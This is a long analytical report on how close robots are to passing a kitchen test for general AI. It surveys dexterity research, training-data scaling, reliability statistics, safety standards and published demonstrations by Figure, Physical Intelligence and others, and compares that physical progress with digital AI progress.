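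People handle objects largely by touch. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick a fallen match off the table, and takes about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has around 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip before dropping it. Other sensors, in the muscles and tendons, measure stretch and force.

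Brooks says no laboratory has yet built touch sensing good enough for tasks like lighting a match. But the woman did light her match, which limits what the videos prove. A reader of the essay raised a harder case, a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is still very different from other people's, and that makers of humanoid robots are promising to match *all* human dexterity at human speed.

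A cook doesn't need all human dexterity, though speed would matter under the Metaculus rules. Touch also seems less essential than Brooks implies. In teleoperation experiments, people do a fair range of housework through robots with crude pincers and little or no sense of touch, guided mainly by sight. However, those operators have handled eggs since childhood and know roughly what the robot's fingers would feel. A neural network trained only on video of their work lacks that experience.

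### How a robot turns pictures into movement

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a vision-language-action model (VLA) into perception, a "brain" and an action module.

Thanks to its earlier training on material from the internet, the model can already recognise a whisk and knows what one is for. To teach it to move, operators guide robots through many tasks by remote control. Each recording pairs what the cameras saw and the instruction with the movements that followed. Training adjusts the network until its predictions resemble the operators' movements, a method called behaviour cloning. Kareer and colleagues write the result as

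π(a<sub>t:t+H</sub> | o<sub>t</sub>, l<sub>t</sub>)

Given what the robot observes at time t (o) and an instruction in words (l), the policy π gives the probability of each possible series of movements (a) from t to t+H. Engineers can fine-tune the policy for a particular job on a smaller set of recordings.

The perception module converts camera images and joint positions into lists of numbers, which the brain combines with the instruction. The action module then produces movements in one of two main ways. It can divide each range of movement into small intervals and choose one, much as a language model chooses the next word, which allows it to reuse language model techniques. Or it can use flow matching, which gives finer control by starting with random numbers and shifting them in stages until they form a smooth path.

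Most recent systems predict a "chunk" of movements at a time. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses chunks of 32, which would last 1.6 seconds at 20 movements a second. A robot that finished each chunk before looking again would be acting on an old picture for most of that time, and an egg can roll off a worktop in less than 1.6 seconds.

Thinking and moving conflict in a similar way. The largest models contain the most information about cooking but take the longest to respond, as Astra's pauses between movements show. Engineers therefore usually split the work between a large, slow model that periodically chooses the next step, such as picking up the spatula, and a smaller, faster one that controls the arm. Kareer and colleagues use one model for both jobs, which writes the next subtask as text and then uses that text as an instruction for its movements. When the work is split,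 only the large model can identify why a pan is smoking, and it may detect the smoke too late.

### Will more data close the gap?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks robots have far less training data than language models had. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he uses an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset at the time contained about one year of data and had taken a bit less than a year to gather. At that rate, it would take 100,000 years to gather as much data for robots as ChatGPT had.

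He doubts that simulation or online video will be an adequate substitute. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but handling objects depends on tiny changes in contact and friction that nobody can model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but software can't reliably recover exact finger movements from a flat image.

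Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work, then collecting data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. A robot cook can't start this way until someone is willing to employ it, and data from sorting packages would teach it little about cooking. Goldberg accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disagrees with the optimists about when.

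The figure of 100,000 years shows how little data there was in 2025. As a forecast, it depends on nobody speeding up the collection, and several companies already have. It also depends on a robot needing as much data as a language model. A robot may need less, since a thirty-year-old human cook has had only thirty years of experience, or more, since a robot learns far less efficiently than a human does.

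Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* includes the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company had 270,000 hours of recordings of people or robots handling things in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The Robot Report puts the set behind its next model, GEN-1, at half a million hours. Others have turned to egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of it, and Dyna Robotics went up to a million hours, according to Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. Converted into years of continuous recording, these sets are large by the standards of 2025 and still small beside Goldberg's target:

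| Data | Source | Approximate years |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a large vision-language model | Goldberg | 100,000 |
| Largest teleoperation set in August 2025 | Goldberg | 1 |
| *EgoScale* human video | Zheng and colleagues | 2.4 |
| GEN-0 | Generalist AI | 31 |
| GEN-1 | The Robot Report | 57 |
| Dyna's human video | Topic Queue | 114 |

Brooks's objection would apply even if the last number were 100,000. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text because people had already developed ways to record each for others to hear, see or read later. Nobody has done this for touch. He thinks more video only adds more of the wrong data, and he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers within decades.

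Another reader of Brooks's essay replied that sceptics used to say a machine could never master language without experience of the things words refer to, and that language models did it anyway. Brooks admits that their success surprised him. But language models are trained on text and produce text, while a robot that learns from video has to produce forces, which video doesn't record. Experiments can test whether it can infer those forces from how things move and bend.

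Zheng and colleagues found that with each doubling of the human video, from 1,000 hours to 20,000, errors in predicting people's wrist and hand movements fell by about the same amount. With more video, the robot, whose hand has 22 movable joints, also got better at tasks such as using tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing liquid into a syringe. But the best version also needed matched recordings, about 50 hours from people and 4 from robots, and most tasks took another 100 demonstrations by remote control.

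*EgoStudy* gives Brooks more support. Yuan and colleagues kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. Errors in predicting where the robot's wrist should go fell by 10% to 20%, but errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position did not consistently improve. This is roughly what one would expect if video shows where a hand goes much better than what its fingers do. Success in a simulated kitchen rose by only about six percentage points, which could be luck in 240 attempts.

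The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Zheng and colleagues had more than ten times as much video, and they measured predictions of human movement, while Yuan and colleagues measured predictions of a robot's movement. Predictions of finger movement might start to improve at the larger scale. Kareer and colleagues used robot data instead of human video to learn when to open and close the gripper, because it was too hard to judge how open a human hand was. They also found that human video helped only after a model had trained on varied enough robot data.

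The best evidence for simply adding more data comes from Dyna's self-reported figures. Topic Queue reports that, after some extra training on robots, the average score on 14 tasks was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with 1 million. The score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% until the video reached 1 million hours, when it rose to 90%. A company press release in The Winchester Sun says 13 minutes of further data were enough for a pair of five-fingered hands to twist open a bottle cap.

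The key example shows that a delicate skill can appear quite suddenly, so we can't be sure that video will never be enough. The averages rose more gradually, by 11 points for every tenfold increase in video. If that continued, getting from 53% to 99% would take over ten billion hours of video, or more than a million years. Progress may not follow that trend, and robots can also improve by practising, but collecting more video looks like an inefficient way to eliminate a robot cook's last few failures.

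Brooks's claim is narrower than his title. In replies to readers, he says he objects only to the idea that ordinary camera video will be enough on its own, not to other kinds of sensor. That narrower claim is probably right about the more delicate work, though three months after his essay Physical Intelligence reported robots that could wash a greasy pan and spread peanut butter, if not very consistently. Both sides of this dispute have commercial interests in it. Brooks and Goldberg have both founded companies that build more specialised robots, and Dyna and Generalist sell the models that Brooks and Goldberg are sceptical about.

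### Fifty steps without a mistake

A robot that is good at each part of a job can still be bad at the whole job. The omelette has nine stages, and if each takes five or six steps, the robot has about 50 chances to make a mistake. Suppose that any mistake ruins the dish, and that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another. If the robot's chance of getting each step right is p, its chance of making a good omelette is p<sup>50</sup>.

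| Success at each step | Omelettes that come out right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99.98% | 99% |

To meet the Metaculus limit of one failed dish in a hundred, the robot can therefore make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

Real cooks make mistakes, but they can often fix them, for example by picking out bits of shell or turning down the heat. Suppose a robot that couldn't fix its mistakes could make only about one every 5,000 steps and still cook reliably. If it could repair nine in ten, it could make one every 500, which means each step would need to succeed about 99.8% of the time. Learning to repair that many mistakes therefore helps as much as becoming ten times more accurate. But the robot has to notice a mistake before it can repair it, and some mistakes can't be undone, such as using sugar instead of salt and only finding out at the table.

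Assuming that steps fail independently is convenient but not very realistic. A robot that can't see well in dim light will make several mistakes in the same dark kitchen and few elsewhere. The same number of mistakes ruins fewer dishes when they cluster like this, so the robot could meet the limit with a somewhat lower success rate at each step. A rate of 99.98% is enough whatever the pattern, because 50 steps that each fail 0.02% of the time can spoil at most 1% of the dishes.

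Showing that a robot fails on fewer than 1% of dishes takes much longer than filming it once. A robot that fails on exactly 1% has a 0.99<sup>n</sup> chance of cooking n dishes without a failure. That chance falls below 5% at 299 dishes, so a judge who wants 95% confidence needs to see 299 successes in a row, or 473 dishes in total if one fails. At the same confidence, twenty successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

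Elite Robots (2026), whose arms Generalist used in developing GEN-1, announced more than 1,800 block stackings and more than 200 box foldings without human intervention. If none of them failed, the failure rate is below about 0.17% for stacking and about 1.5% for folding, each with 95% confidence. The folding results therefore don't quite establish the 99% success that the company advertises. The robot also repeated each task under similar conditions. According to The Robot Report, Generalist says that some jobs need a success rate above 99% to be useful.

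In the kitchen test, the number of kitchens matters as much as the number of dishes. Cooking three hundred omelettes in one kitchen is strong evidence of how well the robot cooks there, but weak evidence of how well it would cook in another. If the robot couldn't cook at all in one home in five, for example because it couldn't switch on the hob, a test in three homes would still have a 51% chance of including none of those homes.

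### Heat, knives and raw egg

A robot cook's mistakes can cause injuries as well as spoil a dish, because it works with flames, hot oil and sharp blades, often near children or pets. Raw egg and chicken can carry salmonella, which cameras can't see, so the robot has to keep track of everything its gripper has touched. It also has to wash the gripper after handling them, which is harder than washing human hands because a gripper has joints, motors and rubber parts and may not be waterproof.

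The robot's body can be dangerous to people nearby. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size humanoid robot while it is walking, which is more than the width of many kitchens. These robots keep their balance with stiff legs and powerful motors, and if they fall, their legs can hit someone hard. Full-size robots are much more dangerous than small ones because doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its weight by eight, and the energy in its movements by at least as much. A robot on wheels avoids most of this problem, and Marcus's version of the test doesn't require legs.

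The main international standard for robots in the home is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for "personal care robots", which include mobile servants. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, design them out where possible, guard against the rest, and warn users about any remaining risk. The hazards include crushing, extreme temperatures and wrong decisions by the robot. Complying with the standard doesn't show that a robot can cook. A commenter on Brooks's essay who appears to work for the robot maker Agility Robotics says that people are still extending the industrial standards to cover humanoids in factories, and that companies can meanwhile keep robots and workers physically apart. A family can't easily keep its distance from a robot in its own kitchen.

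A kitchen robot can cause harm by stopping when something goes wrong, even though that is the usual way to make a machine safe. A two-legged robot that loses power may fall on somebody, and a robot of any shape that freezes with oil heating on the stove may start a fire. The robot has to turn off the heat and put the pan down before it stops, so some of its skills must keep working when others have failed.

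The 1% limit is also far too high for accidents. A household that cooks twice a day makes about 730 meals a year, so a 1% failure rate would spoil about seven of them. Most people would tolerate seven spoiled meals a year, but not seven fires. To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes a fire in fewer than one meal in 100,000, its makers would have to record about 300,000 meals without a fire. That would take a hundred robots, each cooking three meals a day, nearly three years.

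## How close are robots to passing?

By December 2026, nobody had shown a robot passing the kitchen test, and the published results suggest that none was close. Some robots had done chores in homes they had never seen, and others had cooked a few dishes in places prepared for them. To pass, a robot has to cook in kitchens it has never seen. Nearly all the success rates come from the companies that built the robots, and those companies choose what to test and publish.

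### From new homes to new appliances

Physical Intelligence introduced its VLA π0.5 in April 2025, aiming for a robot that could work in homes it had never seen. The model learned from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots like the one in the tests, as well as from stationary robots in many other homes, other kinds of robot, and material on the web. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment of robots for the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the data came from around 104 homes. The company says the robot could put clothes in a laundry basket, tidy things away and make a bed in homes that weren't in the training data, though it often needed more than one try.

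Physical Intelligence measured what each kind of training data contributed by leaving it out. With all the data, the robot completed 83% of tasks that resembled its training. In tests that didn't resemble it, the robot followed the instruction 94% of the time, which is a lower standard, since a robot that reaches for the right spoon may still drop it. Without the recordings from other homes, task completion fell to 57% and instruction following to 33%. This is encouraging for the kitchen test because it suggests that robots cope better with new places when they learn from more places.

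A later model, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar pieces of laundry in a new home. According to Rivière and Denain, the company reported success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans, which took the robot at least ten times as long as a person.

The next model, π0.7, came closer to cooking. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains that earlier models usually got only a short description of each task during training. π0.7 also got instructions for each step, notes on how fast and how well the demonstration had gone, and pictures of what a step should achieve. This let the company train on slow and failed attempts, labelled as such. The company says π0.7 makes espresso, folds laundry and builds boxes as well as its earlier models trained specially for each job. A robot can therefore make coffee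 after practising the task, but Wozniak's test requires it to do so in an unfamiliar house.

The company's main example of a new task was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. According to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), π0.7 succeeded 5% of the time without instructions and 95% of the time when a person guided it through the steps. The person gave only verbal guidance, so most of the failures must have come from planning. Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, blamed some failures on people wording the instructions poorly.

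This kind of failure may be among the easier ones to fix. The company can use recordings of coached attempts to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot may then no longer need a coach. Another AI might also do the coaching, much as GPT-6 Astra chose the robot's steps in Huh and colleagues' HomeBody experiment. But in April 2026, π0.7 couldn't carry out a long series of actions from one command. Exame reports that it failed when asked to make toast from start to finish.

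It is also unclear how new the air fryer task was. Physical Intelligence found only two recordings in its own data of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset. The Decoder watched the public footage and saw a robot arm open an air fryer's drawer and put a bottle inside, which is much like putting in a sweet potato. The company calls those recordings "quite different" from its test, but concedes that its data is so large and varied that it can hardly be certain which tasks are new. A kitchen test would have the same problem, because it is easier to check that a kitchen is new to a robot than that a skill is.

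Physical Intelligence made its latest models available to other firms in October 2026. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload their own recordings, fine-tune a model on them, and run it on their own robots over the internet. The company says the newest model needs less data for fine-tuning than its predecessors. This may well be the right product for a factory or a laundry, but a robot fine-tuned on recordings from a particular kitchen is not being tested in an unseen one when it cooks there.

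### Thirty homes and three chores

The best test in unseen homes came from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. In September 2026 its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robot to work there without any new training. The robot ran on a neural network called Helix 2.5. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules for its three chores:

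| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | One minute per toy |
| Fold towels | The four corners of each towel within an inch of each other | Three minutes per towel |
| Make a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the cover smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

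These rules were fairly strict. The robot got no credit for finishing part of a chore, and a run counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Figure settled the rules and set aside the toys, towels and bedding before the test began. An AI model, with human review, checked that none of these objects had appeared in the training data for the three chores. The company used one version of the network for each chore and didn't adjust it between homes.

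The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви's column in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Chance alone could have moved that figure by about five percentage points either way, and somewhat more if a few homes caused many of the failures. Figure reported all these results itself, and Gulf News notes that no independent reviewers have checked them.

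Figure also tested a version that had the same training for the three chores but no pretraining on Index, the company's collection of videos of everyday human activity. People record the videos with a phone app or wearable cameras, and Леви reports that more than 86,000 people contribute each week. Without Index, the robot succeeded 9% of the time, or 8.3% in Леви's account. Everything else was the same, so the difference must be due to the videos.

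The comparison probably makes Index look slightly better than it should, because the weaker version started from random numbers, whereas Figure's previous network, Helix 02, started from a model already trained on images and text. Starting the weaker version from such a model would have been fairer, but it might not have improved the results much. Physical Intelligence once fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on a set of household tasks, and it completed none of them.

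Figure describes the results as "zero-shot", meaning here that the homes and objects were new to the robot. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* points out that the robot had trained for each chore elsewhere. The Metaculus rules similarly require new kitchens but let the robot practise its dishes beforehand. In this respect, Figure's experiment was roughly the right one for the kitchen test, although it used towels instead of food.

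Mistakes in folding towels and picking up toys are easier to undo than mistakes in cooking. In one of Figure's videos, the robot missed an object, then tried from another angle and got it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A robot can't take salt back out of a soup by trying again. The chores also involved no heat, liquid or blades, yet the robot still failed 44% of the time. A cook that failed that often would get twenty dishes right in a row about once in 100,000 tries. Figure says that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

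The company has also shown a robot working in a full-sized kitchen, though it wasn't cooking there either. OODA Loop's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy* describes a four-minute run in which the robot unloaded a dishwasher, placed the dishes around the room, then reloaded the machine and started it. The run involved 61 actions, with no human operator or resets. But Helix 02 relied on data from the places where it would work, so this was a familiar kitchen. Rivière and Denain, who looked at Figure's dishwasher demonstrations in February 2026, add that its robot handled only larger items, not forks and knives, and was roughly 40% slower than a person.

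### Robots in people's homes

The Chinese company GigaAI has come closest to having a robot make a meal in a home. Its SeeLight S1, a humanoid on wheels, fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes, according to Shen and Du. It also cleared the table and loaded a dishwasher while a second S1 did other housework. The robot did this in a model apartment in Wuhan, not a family's home. The meal wouldn't count under the Metaculus rules, which exclude dishes that need only plating and microwaving.

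GigaAI had sent a first batch of 100 robots for household testing by June 2026. These tests could produce much better evidence than one breakfast, if the company published how many jobs the robots attempted, how many they finished, and how often someone had to help.

Robots may rely on remote human operators, whose help is easy to overlook. According to Market Business News, the company 1X says its NEO robot will arrive with only basic autonomy, and that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, told Epoch AI's readers that remote operators had to handle many of the unusual cases. This help may not matter to a customer who just wants a clean floor, but it matters a great deal in a kitchen test, because unusual cases are where a robot most needs its own intelligence.

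By October 2026, a San Francisco company was betting that humanoids could clean people's homes as a service, Frandino reported for Reuters in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (2026). Cluttered homes are a harder setting than a laboratory, and paying customers have no reason to hide bad work. But mistakes matter less in cleaning than in cooking, and a company can run a useful service with a robot that sometimes needs human help.

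### Holson's Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted the Humanoid Olympic Games, a set of 15 household challenges with bronze, silver and gold levels, to draw attention away from robots that dance and play sports. He demonstrated the challenges himself. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he said he had expected the hardest ones to take a year to a year and a half. Within about three months, robots from Physical Intelligence had done 11 of the 15.

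Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its existing model for each task and says most tasks needed under nine hours of recordings. It claimed silver medals in two of the five categories and gold in the other three, for going through a self-closing door, opening a lock with a key and washing a greasy pan. The robot couldn't physically do the other two gold tasks. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

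Despite its medals, the robot completed its tasks only 52% of the time on average and got 72% of the way through them. The same company's ordinary vision-language model, which had not been trained on robot data before the fine-tuning, completed no tasks and got 9% of the way through on average. So general experience of moving things helped the robot learn new tasks quickly but didn't make it reliable.

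One of the silver-medal tasks was to make a peanut butter sandwich. The company thought this was harder than using the key, because the robot has to scoop with a knife and spread without tearing the bread. Rivière and Denain estimate that the robot took 2.5 times as long as a person would. The sandwich wouldn't count towards the twenty dishes, because it has two ingredients and Metaculus requires three. Another of Holson's silver-medal challenges, cooking a sunny-side-up egg and putting it on a plate, does not appear in the company's report.

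Holson was surprised mainly by how much the robot could do without touch. He had assumed that spreading peanut butter and turning a key would need force sensors, but Physical Intelligence uses only cameras. A wrist camera records the rubber fingers bending, the knife deflecting and the bread squashing, and the network infers the force from those images. This counts against Brooks's expectation that dexterity needs touch, but the robot's success rate was 52%, and touch might have prevented many of the failures.

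These results led Holson to cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He had expected even a useful demonstration in a human space to take much longer. He didn't cut the estimate further because a product can come long after a demonstration. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. He also thinks the robot might fail if someone moved it to another table, changed the lighting or gave it a different sock. He thinks each step towards working more generally takes about ten times as much data.

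### What robots have cooked

Rivière and Denain give the most thorough outside assessment of robot cooking, though they judge other people's published evidence rather than running their own tests. They asked whether any robot could make a salad, a pasta dish and a simple sandwich such as a BLT, including the chopping and peeling. The robot should also be able to learn a similar recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, as a cook who knows spaghetti bolognese can quickly learn carbonara. This is a much easier test than Metaculus's because the food only has to be of reasonable quality.

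They still put cooking in the lowest of their five categories, "early research stage", along with assembling IKEA furniture. Laundry and tidying a bedroom were two categories higher. Separate robots had made an omelette, cooked shrimp in a pan and grilled meat, but each had learned only a narrow routine. As of February 2026, no robot had made pasta or a salad, apart from specialised machines such as the Thermomix. None had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations by building on what it could already cook.

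The best robot cook in the survey was Zippy, a pair of arms that cooks meat on a hot plate. The chefs who use it include one with two Michelin stars. Zippy adjusts its actions to suit the ingredient in the pan, but people peel and cut everything first, which is a large part of most recipes and arguably the part that needs the most dexterity.

Rivière and Denain think robot cooks are already fast enough, since Zippy works at roughly 60% of human speed. That is reasonable if the robot cooks while its owner does something else. But Zippy is too slow for the Metaculus rule, which allows at most 130% of the time a human takes. At 60% of human speed, Zippy takes about 167%.

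Their assessment predates π0.7 and Helix 2.5 and needs a little updating. Coaching π0.7 through a task, then training it to work without the coach, is at least a start on learning recipes from a few examples. But neither model had demonstrated a complete recipe, so cooking would probably stay in the same category.

In July 2026 a humanoid grilled kebabs and made noodles by hand before an audience in Yining, in north-western China, according to SANA's *روبوت بشري ينجح في إعداد الكباب والنودلز خلال عرض حي في الصين*. It had touch sensors in its hands and adjusted its pressure on the dough, which has to stretch without tearing. The developers said it had learned the basic skills in less than a week but was still far from a professional cook's level.

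Handmade noodles are harder to make than most dishes in the February survey, and failures are harder to hide from a live audience. But the robot had a week of training for a few dishes that its makers knew it would cook at the show. In the kitchen test, the robot spends the week getting to know a kitchen and has to use whatever pans and hob it finds there.

Robots can already cook fast if the kitchen is built around them. A machine in Changsha makes a plate of chilli fried pork in just over two minutes, according to China Daily's *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (2026). Software controls the heat, the timing and the seasoning. Such a machine could be excellent for a restaurant, but it doesn't show that a robot can cook in any kitchen.

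Simulated kitchens make it easy to run many attempts at the same tasks. On one such benchmark, RoboCasa365, the model Xiaomi-Robotics-1 averages a 57.4% success rate across the tasks. Another model, ZimaBlue, succeeds 22% of the time at preparing coffee and 16% of the time at searing meat. These figures come from different models, so they don't show that cooking is harder than the other tasks. They are very low for a test in which nothing can burn, overheat or wear out. Since nobody can simulate contact and friction accurately, even a high score would only be a reason to try the robot in a real kitchen.

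### What a video leaves out

A robot that works half the time needs two attempts on average to produce a clean take. If π0.7 loaded the air fryer on its own 5% of the time, its makers could expect one good take in every twenty, and that take would look the same to viewers as one from a robot that worked every time.

Speeding up a video also makes a robot's pauses look shorter, and a long pause while cooking can burn an onion. Physical Intelligence plays its partners' footage at twice normal speed and labels it as sped up. Rivière and Denain found videos of robots tidying bedrooms at up to ten times normal speed.

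The setting can also be more familiar to the robot than it looks. Rivière and Denain noticed that Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock. Other videos leave out part of the job. Tesla's Optimus robot dropped a rubbish bag into an outdoor bin, but it hadn't taken the bag out of the indoor bin, tied it or carried it there. Similarly, a cooking video that begins with chopped onions in a bowl leaves out the chopping.

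Long, uncut recordings are better evidence than short clips. Figure published an hour of a humanoid sorting packages, in which it got about 95% of them right at roughly a quarter of a worker's speed. Viewers could see it struggle and recover, which a short clip would probably have left out. The company also released about four hours of footage from its 30 homes, but that averages only 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts. Folding four towels took the robot more than five minutes, so at normal speed the footage can show only some of the attempts.

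Records of paid work can be better evidence still. Dyna Robotics says its robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients over three months, and that 99% passed the quality check. In a separate 24-hour run, it folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. These are the company's own figures, but they include failures. They show that a robot can come close to the reliability the kitchen test requires when it repeats one simple task, but nobody has published a comparable record for cooking.

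### The Metaculus criteria

No public demonstration seems to have tested the twenty-dish requirement or included enough dishes to measure the failure rate. Nobody has shown a robot cooking in three kitchens it hadn't seen before, though Figure has shown that testing in thirty homes is practical. Several cooking robots have come near the speed limit or beaten it, but only with prepared ingredients or special equipment.

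The week allowed for learning the kitchen is the least studied part of the test, and it could help robots considerably. In the spice rack experiment, three hours of recorded demonstrations from a new kitchen more than doubled the robot's success rate. A company taking the test could spend the whole week recording demonstrations, if the judges accepted them as part of the robot's learning.

The table lists the best result any robot has achieved on each criterion. A robot that matched all of these results would still fail, and no single robot comes close to matching them all.

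| Metaculus criterion | Nearest public result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| At least three kitchens not seen in training | Figure: 30 unseen homes | The robot tidied, folded and made beds, but didn't cook |
| At least twenty non-trivial dishes | Yining humanoid: kebabs and handmade noodles | Most of the dishes, and any test in an unfamiliar kitchen |
| At most 1% failures | Dyna: 0.6% over more than 850 napkins | A failure rate for cooking; Figure's robot failed 44% of its chores |
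| At most 130% of a professional's time | Zippy: about 167%, with ingredients already cut | Enough speed, and the preparation; the faster Changsha machine uses special equipment |
| At most one week to learn the kitchen | Figure: no learning time in each home | Any cooking after that week |
| Ordinary kitchen, and more than microwaving | SeeLight S1: bread and microwaved chicken in a model apartment | A dish that requires real preparation |

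## Is digital capability likely to stay ahead of physical capability?

Digital capability will probably stay ahead of physical capability for at least several more years, though nobody can predict the size of the lead with much confidence. By mid-2026, the best AI models could often complete software tasks that take an expert many hours, but the best robot tested in unfamiliar homes failed nearly half the time at chores that take minutes. If the kitchen test were required, the size of this gap would determine how long a system that met every other standard for AGI would go without the label.

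### Marcus's five predictions in late 2026

Four of Marcus's five predictions from 2022 are about digital tasks and the fifth is about the cook, so they allow a rough comparison. He doesn't seem to have published a score for them. The nearest thing is his remark in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, which include versions of all four digital predictions. He didn't name the tasks he had in mind, so his remark is compatible with AI having done all four or none of them, and models have improved a good deal since he wrote it.

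Tests on long videos give some evidence about how well AI can understand films. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that Gemini 1.5 Pro, by then an old Google model, scored 81.7% on questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. But METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning, because each question tends to concern a few moments. A model could do well by finding the right scene without following the story. The film task in the bet with Brundage also requires the AI to know when to laugh.

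Novels should be easier, because the whole book is text. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, in a copy from January 2025, showed a related forecast with a 99% chance that AI would manage the novel before 2030. The remaining doubt is about the word "reliably". In his review of 2025, Marcus still regarded hallucination, in which a model makes things up, as unsolved.

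Few people could meet the standard set by the code prediction. To have even a 50% chance of writing 10,000 lines without a bug, a programmer must average less than one bug in about 14,400 lines. Models have become much better at long programming jobs, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its test tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. Models also score substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

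Turning proofs into symbolic form suits a machine well because software can check each line, so the AI can detect a wrong step immediately and easily try again. The difficulty is in handling arbitrary proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage softened the test to require the AI to get 20 papers right. The papers come from different areas of mathematics and rely mainly on results already in formal libraries. A system that succeeds with 90% of such papers would pass only about 12% of the time, and it would need to succeed with nearly 97% of them to have an even chance of passing.

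On this evidence, a lenient judge and a strict one might score the five predictions like this:

| Can AI do it? | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a film | Yes | Not shown | Following a plot is more than finding a scene |
| Understand a novel | Yes | Probably | Occasional invented details |
| Cook in any kitchen | No | No | No robot has cooked even a few dishes in several new kitchens |
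| Write 10,000 lines without a bug | Nearly | No | One bug is enough to fail |
| Formalise arbitrary proofs | Yes | Not shown | Most proofs are not all proofs |

The judges agree completely only about the cook. That doesn't settle the original bet, which was about 2029.

### How fast is each side improving?

The best-known measure of digital progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes an expert. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon for software tasks has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

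Nobody has published a series like this for cooking. METR's closest equivalent is for driving. METR took data from a website that tracks how far Tesla's cars travel on the company's self-driving software before a person takes over, and converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures occur at a constant rate, as the estimate from Phil's coffee trial also assumed, Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for programming, mathematics and science questions.

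The Tesla figures are rough, partly because drivers may switch the software on only where they trust it. The figures also cover only one company's cars. METR thinks Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the necessary data. The Tesla figures are still useful because they come from real roads, while nearly all the digital figures come from benchmarks.

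Models lag in tests where they have to use a computer through its screen. METR found that their horizons there were about 50 times shorter than in the other digital areas and roughly two years behind, but growing about as fast. In one of these tests, more than 75% of the failures its designers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, even when the model had planned the right steps. This seems similar to the trouble robots have with their hands, though on a smaller scale.

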